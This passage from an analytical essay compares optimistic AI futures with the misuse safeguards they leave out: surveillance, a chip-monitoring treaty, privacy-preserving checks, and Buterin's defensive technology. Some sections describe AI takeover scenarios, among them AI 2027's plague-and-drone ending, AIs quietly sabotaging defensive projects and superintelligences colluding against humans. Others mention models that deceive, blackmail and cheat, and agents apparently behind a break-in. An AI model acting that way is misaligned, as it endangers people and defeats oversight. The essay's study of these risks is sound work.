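But the organisers' wording of the question influenced the answers. The futurist David Wood published his entry's answers in *Timeline to 2045* (2022). The first of the 13 questions was how the imagined world had kept AGI "safe and controlled", at least so far. Wood's answer, a global AGI safety project built around principles from a 2021 book, deals with rogue AI but not with misuse.

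The same is true of the winner, *To Light* by Mako Yass. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine a World* describes its two main inventions, a pill that protects against most diseases and tests that reveal an AI's intentions before its release. The tests might catch an AI that was planning to turn on people, but they would not prevent misuse. The pill might help with misuse if it also worked against diseases designed to defeat it.

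Second prize went to *Core Central*, by a team of seven academics, several from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), the team thought its AI systems would be "incredibly dangerous" without safety measures, so it invented a body to oversee them. Their imagined world runs on one central AGI system, which leaves few places where misuse could start but makes whoever controls it extremely powerful.

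Another finalist, Jackson Wagner, summarised several entries, including his own, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In his world, prediction markets and new forms of voting make governments wiser. They then recognise the threat, which here too is misaligned AI, and agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely.

The rule against catastrophes also covered only a short time, since an entry had to explain how its world survived at least five years of AGI. Even if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten every year, a world would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years, so an entrant could satisfy the rules by describing good luck. One contestant said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it did in the contestant's story and for people to handle it well enough to survive.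 The contestant expected AGI to develop much more slowly. Someone who read only the story would not learn that its author thought survival at that speed so unlikely.

### Why leave them out

Amodei gives the best defence of hopeful writing. He says he usually talks about risks because market forces will probably deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he says, while the risks depend on what people do. But he argues that a plan that only addresses dangers leaves out what people are trying to protect. People who disagree also need some outcome in which they are all better off, or they will have little reason to set aside their differences. He thinks fear can motivate people too, but isn't enough.

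The Future of Life Institute had a similar reason. Its organisers thought films and novels about the future were overwhelmingly dystopian, and hoped detailed pictures of a good future would inspire people to start building it. On this view, another story about a plague or a robot uprising would add little.

Both defences rely on someone covering the risks elsewhere, and in Amodei's case someone did. Anthropic publishes a great deal about risk, and he later wrote a long essay on it. Yass also wrote an appendix to his winning entry and told Wagner's readers that it examined his proposals in "brighter and harsher light". Discussing the risks separately is reasonable, though that discussion may not reach the people who read the optimistic vision.

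Bostrom's case is different because he is running a thought experiment. To ask whether a life without work could be meaningful, he has to set other troubles aside, much as a physics teacher ignores air resistance to explain gravity. If life would be empty even in the safest possible world, better security can't fix that, and the problem is easier to see if we assume the world is secure. But security still bears on what gives people's lives a point, because people who helped guard civilisation would have at least one job that mattered, whereas if an AI did all the guarding, they would be as idle as the book supposes.

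The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also offers a political argument for saying little, on Altman's behalf, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He argues that any future with superintelligence will force people to trade away things they hold sacred, and that whoever names those trades first will be attacked, especially if it isn't yet clear that anyone has to make them. So it may be wiser to wait until the world is richer and has superintelligent help. Mowshowitz was writing about economic policy, but the argument applies at least as well to surveillance or limits on who may own a powerful AI.

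Mowshowitz does not excuse the omissions in Altman's essay. He thinks both Altman and Amodei spend most of their time "hand waving away all the important concerns", and that the questions Altman skips will decide whether a singularity stays gentle. He picks out Altman's remark that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. As Mowshowitz points out, this modest-sounding remark amounts to a claim that people will be alive, which is roughly what a safety plan would have to establish.

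A writer's commercial interests matter too. Amodei warns that a company that talks up AI's benefits can look like a propagandist, or as if it wanted to distract people from the harms. When the head of an AI company assumes that AI will be safe, the assumption also supports selling more AI with fewer rules. Mowshowitz found it hard not to read Altman's closing lines as a plea against regulation. Altman may well be sincere, but readers would be right to ask him for more detail than they ask of Bostrom, a philosopher with no AI to sell.

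### Putting the protection back

An author can fairly leave a safeguard out of an optimistic vision if adding it would change nothing else in that vision. Much of *Machines of Loving Grace* passes this test. For example, a cure for Alzheimer's disease works equally well whether or not laboratories screen their staff.

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he doesn't think it right to force treatment on people who refuse it. For malaria or cancer this would be a great success, because each person who gets the medicine is better off. But if the medicine is a vaccine against a designed plague, the plague keeps spreading through people who haven't had it. A world that relied on such vaccines would have to distribute them much faster than Amodei expects, and governments might be tempted to make them compulsory.

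Amodei also hopes that dissidents under dictatorships will carry an AI adviser that the dictator cannot block or censor. Police in a democracy would be equally unable to block or censor a terrorist's adviser unless the company running it refused certain requests, which would require some way of checking what users asked. The dissident would then depend on the company's discretion. This is probably workable in Amodei's world, where a few democracies and their companies already control the best AI.

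Altman's vision can't accommodate this as easily, because it centres on cheap and widely available superintelligence. A biology student in 2035 might want to design a harmless virus that kills the bacteria in an infected wound, while a man living nearby wants to design a harmful one. What she is able to do depends on which safeguard her world uses against him.

Suppose a few companies run the superintelligence and rent it out. They can refuse the man's requests, but to distinguish him from the student they have to check what both of them ask, and she may need to prove who she is before she gets an answer about viruses. She has cheap access, as Altman wants, but the companies, or the governments that instruct them, decide what billions of people may learn. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's wish that no company or country should hold too much of the technology.

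Suppose instead that everybody can run a copy at home. Power is then spread out and nobody reads the student's questions, but nobody can make the man's copy refuse him either. Protection has to come from somewhere else. Firms that sell genetic material might inspect both their orders, or cheap filters might clean the air in every building. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) explicitly accepts this trade-off in its scenarios for advanced AI, writing that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but need strong defences against misuse. Altman mentions no such defences, so they would be a large addition to his vision.

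The most charitable reading of Altman is that alignment would already prevent these attacks. He defines it as getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want in the long term, which is broader than obeying the user. Hardly anybody wants a plague, so an AI aligned in this sense would refuse to help someone start one. But if everyone has a copy, the alignment must survive owners who try to remove it, and Esvelt's experiment suggests that retraining is cheap. Mowshowitz also asks how users can have a lot of freedom if their AI agents all act on what society wants, and who decides what that is. For biological weapons the answer seems easy, since a ban would have almost universal support. It would be much harder for research that might lead to either a weapon or a cure.

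Altman's general answer to mistakes is that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". Most of the history of technology supports him. Cars and aeroplanes became much safer because people studied crashes, and releasing AI gradually has let companies find faults while the stakes were low. But people can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it, and Mowshowitz compares some events to decapitation, which people can't adapt to.

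Altman notes that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. The number of malicious users also grows with scale. On Bostrom's guess about the size of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, a service with 500 million users would have at least 500 of them as customers. Altman wants everyone to be a user, which would raise that number further.

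Altman's plan also depends on solving alignment before distributing AI widely, but his own account of events makes this order difficult to keep. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that hundreds of millions of people already depend on ChatGPT. If AI improves continuously and people get each version soon after it is ready, there may never be a moment when alignment is finished and distribution can begin. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was looking past superintelligence to what might come next, for the first time in more than a decade. A week earlier, OpenAI had found that its own AI agents had probably carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Alignment was plainly unfinished by then, although AI was already widely distributed.

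### Amodei's second essay

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, supplies much of what Amodei had left out of his earlier essay. It begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei explains that the earlier essay described a civilisation that had already reached adulthood, while this one is about getting there. He repeats his definition of powerful AI almost word for word, so both essays concern the same kind of AI.

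He sorts the dangers into five kinds. AI systems might pursue goals of their own, terrorists might use them to cause destruction, and dictators or companies might use them to seize power. Even peaceful AI might put many people out of work or concentrate wealth, and the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways that nobody foresees. Terrorists were absent from the first essay but now have their own category, which includes his argument about biological attack.

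Amodei, who had earlier mentioned rogue AI only in brackets, now discusses it at length. He rejects the view that an AI would never do anything dangerous unless someone asked it to, because researchers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat arguments about how AI behaves turn out to be wrong. In his view, training is unpredictable and produces all sorts of strange behaviour, some of which could be persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might have read too many stories in which AIs rebel, or might decide that people deserve to die because of how they treat animals. A careful society would guard against such behaviour even if it were unlikely.

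For protection, he favours voluntary action by companies and government rules that are as simple and light as possible, because heavy regulation often backfires. But he thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually become necessary, if evidence of a specific and imminent danger appears. So the amount of control in his future depends on facts that nobody has yet. The first essay has no such condition, so its readers could easily think the freedoms it describes are secure.

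Mowshowitz had been scathing about the earlier essay, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he called this one good in many respects and said it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. He thought it would most help people who knew the basics and were willing to listen to Amodei, though he still saw major problems in it.

The two essays describe overlapping periods, although the image of growing up suggests that the dangers come first and the benefits later. In the first, Amodei describes the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and in the second, the dangers begin at that point or slightly before. Dangerous knowledge would therefore accumulate fastest while biologists were getting through a century of work, and patients would receive the new cures while the emergency measures were in force. Together, the essays describe a more guarded world than the first does alone. It has the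 same medicines, but also AI services that block some questions about biology, laws that bind AI companies, and a coalition of democracies that keeps the best chips from its rivals.

The danger of engineered plagues may not end the way adolescence does. If designing a plague remained easier than stopping one, Amodei's grown-up civilisation would still need someone to keep watch, however wise it had become.

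## Futures kept safe by surveillance and preventive policing

Bostrom relies on preventive policing to stop lone attackers whose weapons are easy to make. Nobody knows in advance who will attack, so the police would have to monitor people who have done nothing wrong, and the most direct way to do that is to monitor everyone.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" is named after a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could see every inmate. In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound all day to remote computers, where AI programs work out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

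If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a huge, always-open monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and AI programs and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the cameras would see whatever people typed and read.

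Bostrom supposes the price could fall to about $140 per person a year. That comes to $1.1 trillion for eight billion people, and he puts it at less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. He doesn't say how he arrived at $140, so the figure is better read as an illustration than an estimate.

Bostrom discusses this system seriously but stops short of recommending it. He deliberately chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of everything such a system could do. He thinks that a state making full use of 2019 technology could already prevent a good share of the attacks that easily made weapons would allow, and that the public would demand such a system after losing a few major cities.

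A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, so it might be too late to start once a dangerous technology has appeared. One answer is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on for its own purposes. Even so, he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun by frightened politicians in a crisis.

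He also sketches milder versions. In one, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tag. In another, the system would send each suspicious clip, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigating.

### Watching people, materials or computers

The police could also monitor the materials and equipment that attackers need. To guard against biological weapons, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Suppliers would check their customers' identities, laboratories would track dangerous materials and monitor their scientists, and amateurs might need a licence. He doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as glow-in-the-dark house plants, are worth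 the risk.

Some controls of this kind already exist. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its checks on people who work with dangerous germs. Bostrom argues that an attacker can avoid such rules by going to a country with laxer ones. He adds that the rules mostly control samples of germs, although the danger lies increasingly in information and equipment.

Computing hardware is the third thing to watch, and it matters mainly for AI. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. The table roughly compares what each kind of monitoring would do.

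| Threat | Watching people | Watching materials and equipment | Watching computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loner with a designed germ | Works if his preparations look unusual | Works while he needs something scarce | Helps if he depends on AI in monitored data centres |
| Cyberattack | Catches a person at a keyboard, but not AI agents working alone | Little help | Catches large attacks that run on monitored chips |
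| Secret training of a powerful AI | Might expose the researchers | Little help, apart from tracking chips | Works while training needs many chips |
| AI that has escaped control | Little help | Helps if it has to order supplies | Keeps it out of large data centres, but not off ordinary computers |
| Weapons made by a government | Little help, because the government runs the cameras | Helps if foreign inspectors can enter | Helps if foreign inspectors can enter |

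The tag is the only one of these that might still work against a weapon made from household goods. But it monitors what people do with their hands, and in the futures that Amodei and Altman describe, machines do much of the work. Someone could instruct an automated laboratory to make a pathogen and be elsewhere while it did so. The police would then have to monitor the orders the laboratory receives as well as the person. Bostrom does not discuss this weakness.

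### A treaty that watches chips and researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty that shows how monitoring of hardware and research might work. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The researchers mainly fear rogue AI, but they expect a halt to also limit misuse.

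The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

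To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a model without the required permission, but could hardly train a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find.

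Inspectors inside the declared facilities would use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also take advantage of the fact that, with the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Chips connected by slow cables can therefore run a model but cannot practically train a large one. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

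Counting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the treaty would also ban some AI research. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, although millions of people know the basics. This part of the plan would also put people under surveillance, but mainly thousands of them rather than billions.

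All this would be much less intrusive than a camera around every neck, but the treaty would do little about models that people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody can take back the ones they published. The treaty would forbid further training on them only above 10²³ operations. Esvelt's team spent a few hundred dollars on retraining an open model. That sum would buy far less computation than a week on 16 H100s, so work like theirs would not require permission.

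The treaty is also meant to take effect before anyone has built an AI that could do AI research by itself, whereas the hopeful depictions begin after that point. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. If superintelligence already existed, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do as well as where the chips were.

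### Checking without looking

Monitoring might be more acceptable if the checker learned only whether somebody had broken a rule. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) discuss how to build such systems in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They use *structured transparency* for an arrangement that enforces preset rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

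Surveillance video is much worse in this respect. Police who check it to find out whether a suspect was in a certain street also see everyone else who was there. A supervisor appointed to prevent abuse can also see everything, and might abuse that access. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can reduce both problems.

Suppose that a company making DNA to order has to check each order against a secret list of dangerous sequences. The five components that Trask and colleagues describe would work like this:

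- **Input privacy:** The checking system compares the order with the list while both remain encrypted, so the checker can't read a harmless customer's research and the customer can't read the list.
- **Output privacy:** The checker receives only "match" or "no match", and nobody can work backwards from the answer to the order or the list.
- **Input verification:** A cryptographic proof shows that the order under test is the one the machine is about to make.
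- **Output verification:** Another proof shows that the system ran the agreed test and did not skip it.
- **Flow governance:** Several independent bodies must agree before anyone can change the list or the test.

One way to do this is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate an answer together without seeing each other's data. In 2020 such methods were slow or needed heavy network traffic, and general-purpose software for them did not yet exist. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same five components to AI. These components would suit the draft treaty, since inspectors need to know whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model but don't need to see customers' files or military secrets.

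Bostrom suggests building his panopticon in a similar way, so that it could operate only if several independent bodies consented. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat hard to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

A system can protect privacy in this way and still enforce a bad rule. Trask and colleagues warn that the "ideal" flow of information it enforces may be ideal only for its designers, and a dictator could use such a system to look for dissidents. The method also works best when the test is exact. A computer can test whether a DNA sequence matches a list, but there is no exact test for whether a man mixing chemicals in his kitchen intends to kill people. The system would have to guess, and each false alarm would expose an innocent person's life to an officer.

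The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed almost the opposite remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras everywhere, one where only the police see the pictures and another where any citizen can look through any public camera and watch the police at work in their headquarters. Brin expected cameras to spread whether or not people wanted them, so he thought the important question was who could use them.

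Mutual visibility, in which citizens and officials can all watch one another, is a good way to deter abuse of power by officials, who would know they were being watched. It is less effective against a poisoner. Neighbours might notice a strange laboratory on camera, but the same footage would show other would-be poisoners how to build one, and the original poisoner could see the police coming.

### How many innocent people the system would flag

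False alarms are a problem for any system that screens everyone, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that eight of the world's eight billion people are preparing an attack. A program checks everybody, never misses an attacker, and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag the eight attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a one in 100,000 chance of being an attacker. To reduce the false alarms to eight, the program could wrongly flag only one innocent person in a billion.

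These results are for a single round of checks. The tags record continuously, so the program might check everybody every day. If its mistakes were independent from one day to the next, it would raise about 290 million false alarms a year.

This rules out arresting people because a program has flagged them, but it doesn't rule out monitoring. If an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, a day's 800,000 alarms would take roughly 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a system costing $1.1 trillion a year could easily afford. Most innocent people who were flagged would have a short, annoying conversation.

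If the officers recognised every attacker and cleared all but one in 1,000 innocent people, they would be left with 800 innocent suspects and eight attackers, or 100 to one. Bostrom guesses that, after several great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But with 800 new innocent suspects every day, the total would approach 300,000 a year.

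The real numbers could be better or worse. Mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as virologists, home brewers and farmers who store fertiliser, so fewer innocent people would be affected, but those people might find life close to unbearable. An officer looking at the same ambiguous video as the program might make the same mistake, so the second check would remove fewer errors than estimated. No program catches every attacker, and if safety requires stopping all but one attempt in several thousand, operators will set the program to react to slight suspicions, and false alarms will increase.

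Screening works much better when the attacker needs something rare. If only 100,000 people had access to the equipment for making a germ, a program with the same error rate would flag about ten innocent people in each round, and officers could investigate all of them properly. This is a strong reason to control equipment before considering filming the whole population. The advantage would disappear if people could make the germ without that equipment.

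### Common ingredients, ordinary computers and unwilling states

In Bostrom's view, whether the police can stop an attack made from common materials depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. The panopticon would work well against a weapon that took months of odd work in a cellar. A weapon that someone could assemble in ten minutes from glass, metal and a battery would be far harder to stop, because the work might look like mending a lamp until it was nearly finished. The government might then have to ban innocent activities because they resembled the dangerous one.

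AI presents a similar difficulty because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a single H100 chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. After just over four years, an undeclared cluster of 16 could do in a week what would have taken it two years at the start.

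Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if technical progress continued. They are not sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Even with the ban on research, a single discovery could undo years of protection. The transformer, for example, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. They also concede that the treaty would fail if someone found a different route to superintelligence that needed few chips. They believe the plan would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, and they warn that delay would make it less reliable.

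Some states would refuse to monitor their citizens. In a world where one germ could kill billions, Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it governed itself well otherwise and refused only because its constitution protected privacy. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose the necessary measures on everyone else in an emergency.

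A country that refuses limits on AI is easier to pressure, because it needs chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, although China is developing its own supply chain. The coalition would sell neither chips nor chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty. Tracking chips is attractive for the same reason in the scenario *AI 2040*. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, so withholding supplies could not force a government to put its own citizens under camera surveillance.

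If trade restrictions failed, Scher and colleagues would permit sabotage of computer systems and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. It has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues would consider one such failure with superintelligence about as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. But some of the countries best able to build a secret AI project already have nuclear weapons, and bombing their data centres could start a nuclear war.

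## Futures in which defence beats attack

Cameras and treaties try to stop people from attacking. Another approach is to make attacks fail, which is what Bostrom means by closing a vulnerability. If cheap protection were good enough, nobody would need to find the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, bases his vision of the future on this idea.

*d/acc* (2025) describes an imagined pandemic scare in 2042, which might have been five times worse than Covid had it happened twenty years earlier. A day after scientists sequence the new virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. Published instructions should let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because filters and ventilation already clean the air they breathe. Someone with a weak immune system uses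 an AI assistant on his own device to find restaurants with safe air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the virus has gone.

The police play no part in this story. It would make little difference whether the virus came from an animal or a cult, except that a cult could try again.

### What Buterin wants to speed up

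Buterin's "d/acc" stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He introduced it in an essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, whether the threat is germs, physical attack, hacking or misinformation.

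This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, with the added condition that protection must not depend on a central authority. Buterin gives Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an example of what he wants to avoid, because central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He points to Covid, which government-funded research may have started, and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne. He also thinks free societies need defence to be easy. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest of them rules.

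Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that if human-level AI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there would be no time to build all these defensive technologies, and somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous ones. His first answer is legal liability for the harm AI does. Users and AI companies would be liable, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give everyone with a network or a laboratory a reason to secure it.

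If that weren't enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. One set of signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could exempt its own army. He calls both measures stopgaps, since he expects a laptop to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. The chip controls also conflict a little with the rest of the programme, because three organisations that can shut down industrial AI chips worldwide are a central authority, even if a weak one.

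### The reply to AI 2027

Buterin's most detailed case for defence is a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading germs, waits until they have infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

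In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

He begins with airborne disease and guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected would cut it by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system in the airways by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. By the usual textbook estimate, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would be barely enough and a factor of 10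 too little. All three factors are rough guesses, and someone designing a pathogen who knew about these defences could aim for one that is more contagious than measles or spreads by touch.

Buterin also wants machines that continuously sequence genetic material in the environment to detect unfamiliar viruses. A germ could then hardly reach everyone undetected. Further ahead, he imagines a wearable device that prints and injects whatever the body needs to fight a new infection. He admits that these measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks it is intuitively clearer how to defend against those, but doesn't say how.

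He expects software security to end up strongly favouring defenders. He thinks that once good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers will run it on their own code before release, so attackers will have no bugs left to find. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which is weak because he took it from an AI-generated survey. He concedes that most security experts are less optimistic. But he makes a good point that if a hundred million superintelligent programmers could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than Kokotajlo and Alexander suppose.

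The last defence is against persuasion, since an AI that could talk people out of protecting themselves would not need to break through their other defences. Buterin hopes for more varied media and for personal AI assistants loyal to their users. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst that is also superhuman, though slightly weaker.

He says the defences work only if local forces outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, and if Consensus-1 can neither hack everyone's defences at once nor control information so completely that nobody bothers to resist. Even then he doesn't promise a clean victory, but he thinks a high chance of the attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose. This deterrent wouldn't work on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members are willing to die.

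### Armour or hunting

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep", such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, to those that "hunt down all the wolves", such as universal surveillance. He thinks universal surveillance can't work unless one power dominates the world, and he warns that a powerful AI could take over a top-down security system and use it to attack. Protective defences are safer in this respect, because an air filter is not much use to whoever captures it.

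Kokotajlo posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and discussed it there with others. He agreed that armour is better when it is an option, but pointed out that sometimes it isn't. For example, we deal with murder by hunting murderers, since nobody could make everyone wear body armour all the time. He would decide case by case, and he thinks armour is inadequate against superintelligence. He thinks the best strategy there is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy, even if some weaker ones aren't.

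Hunting would take more than the comparison with murder suggests. Police usually catch a murderer after the murder, which would be too late with a germ that could kill billions, and catching people beforehand would take something like Bostrom's panopticon. So there is a strong reason to spend heavily on armour against pandemics, even if it is imperfect.

### Who would build the defences

Most of the argument on LessWrong was about who would own the AI that designs the defences. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the ending where everyone dies, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so Buterin's loyal assistants can't exist. He also imagined that the leading companies had bought, joined or crushed their rivals by 2028, so the new medicines would come from the same AIs that were planning the attack. The AI researcher Abram Demski added that those AIs could fail to develop any defence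 that stood in their way, or develop it badly.

The researcher Tom Davidson thought people might notice. Employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, get a separate list from human experts, and become suspicious if the AI had missed something obvious. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could visibly fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered. Some employees would conclude that it was hostile, but not enough of them to act. Davidson remained more hopeful, though he also doubted that the company would make the effort.

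They also disagreed about speed. Kokotajlo accepted that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare against bioweapons quickly enough. But he feared that even a six-month lead would be too large to overcome, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson answered that taking over the world also requires physical infrastructure, which takes years to build, so a six-month lead need not be decisive. That is a fair point about a takeover, but less reassuring about a plague, because germs reproduce on their own.

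Several superintelligences would not necessarily help. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought that if all of them were hostile, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to humans in return for a reward. Finnveden liked the idea of such deals, but doubted that people would make an offer that was both large enough and believable to the AIs.

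Commenters also argued that strong defences in one area would not save people who were weak in another. One of them, Viliam, suggested that an AI could release a virus, poison the drinking water and turn household appliances into weapons at the same time, then send drones after the survivors. Kokotajlo's example was France, whose power grid might withstand superintelligent hackers while its army lost to a vast force of robots. If an attacker could win by any of five routes, and each route's defences independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 59 per cent. Buterin's lower standard of deterrence partly answers this, because the chance of success also shrinks for an attacker who needs several routes to work at once.

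In all these exchanges the strongest AI is on the attacking side. The hopeful depictions describe the opposite situation, in which the best systems do what their makers intend and a cult has only an older or stolen one. Worries about sabotage and disloyal assistants then mostly disappear, so Buterin's argument is stronger when the attackers are human than when the attacker is Consensus-1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection that applies to both. He had not yet read Buterin's essay when he commented, but his question was for anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead. Some people had developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He added that even after Covid, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses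 more dangerous in order to study them. People do sometimes act in advance, at least when they know the deadline. Governments and companies repaired most of the year-2000 date bugs before they did any harm.

### Why more effort on both sides can change who wins

Buterin expects defenders to win in software once both sides have very capable tools. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had given a theoretical reason for this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their models, when attackers and defenders increase their effort by the same proportion, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

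Garfinkel and Dafoe start with an invasion. A small army defending a long border is spread thin, so the attacker can gather his troops at one point and break through. If both armies grow, he can at first push more soldiers through the gap. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. Eventually the defender has enough to fill every position, and since defending a position is easier than storming it, the attacker can no longer break through. France left its border with Belgium outside the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded that way in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

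The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold together:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough effort, the defender can cover every point.
- With less effort, the attacker can find a point that the defender has left weak.
- Success at one point gives the attacker some success overall, and failure at all of them means failure overall.

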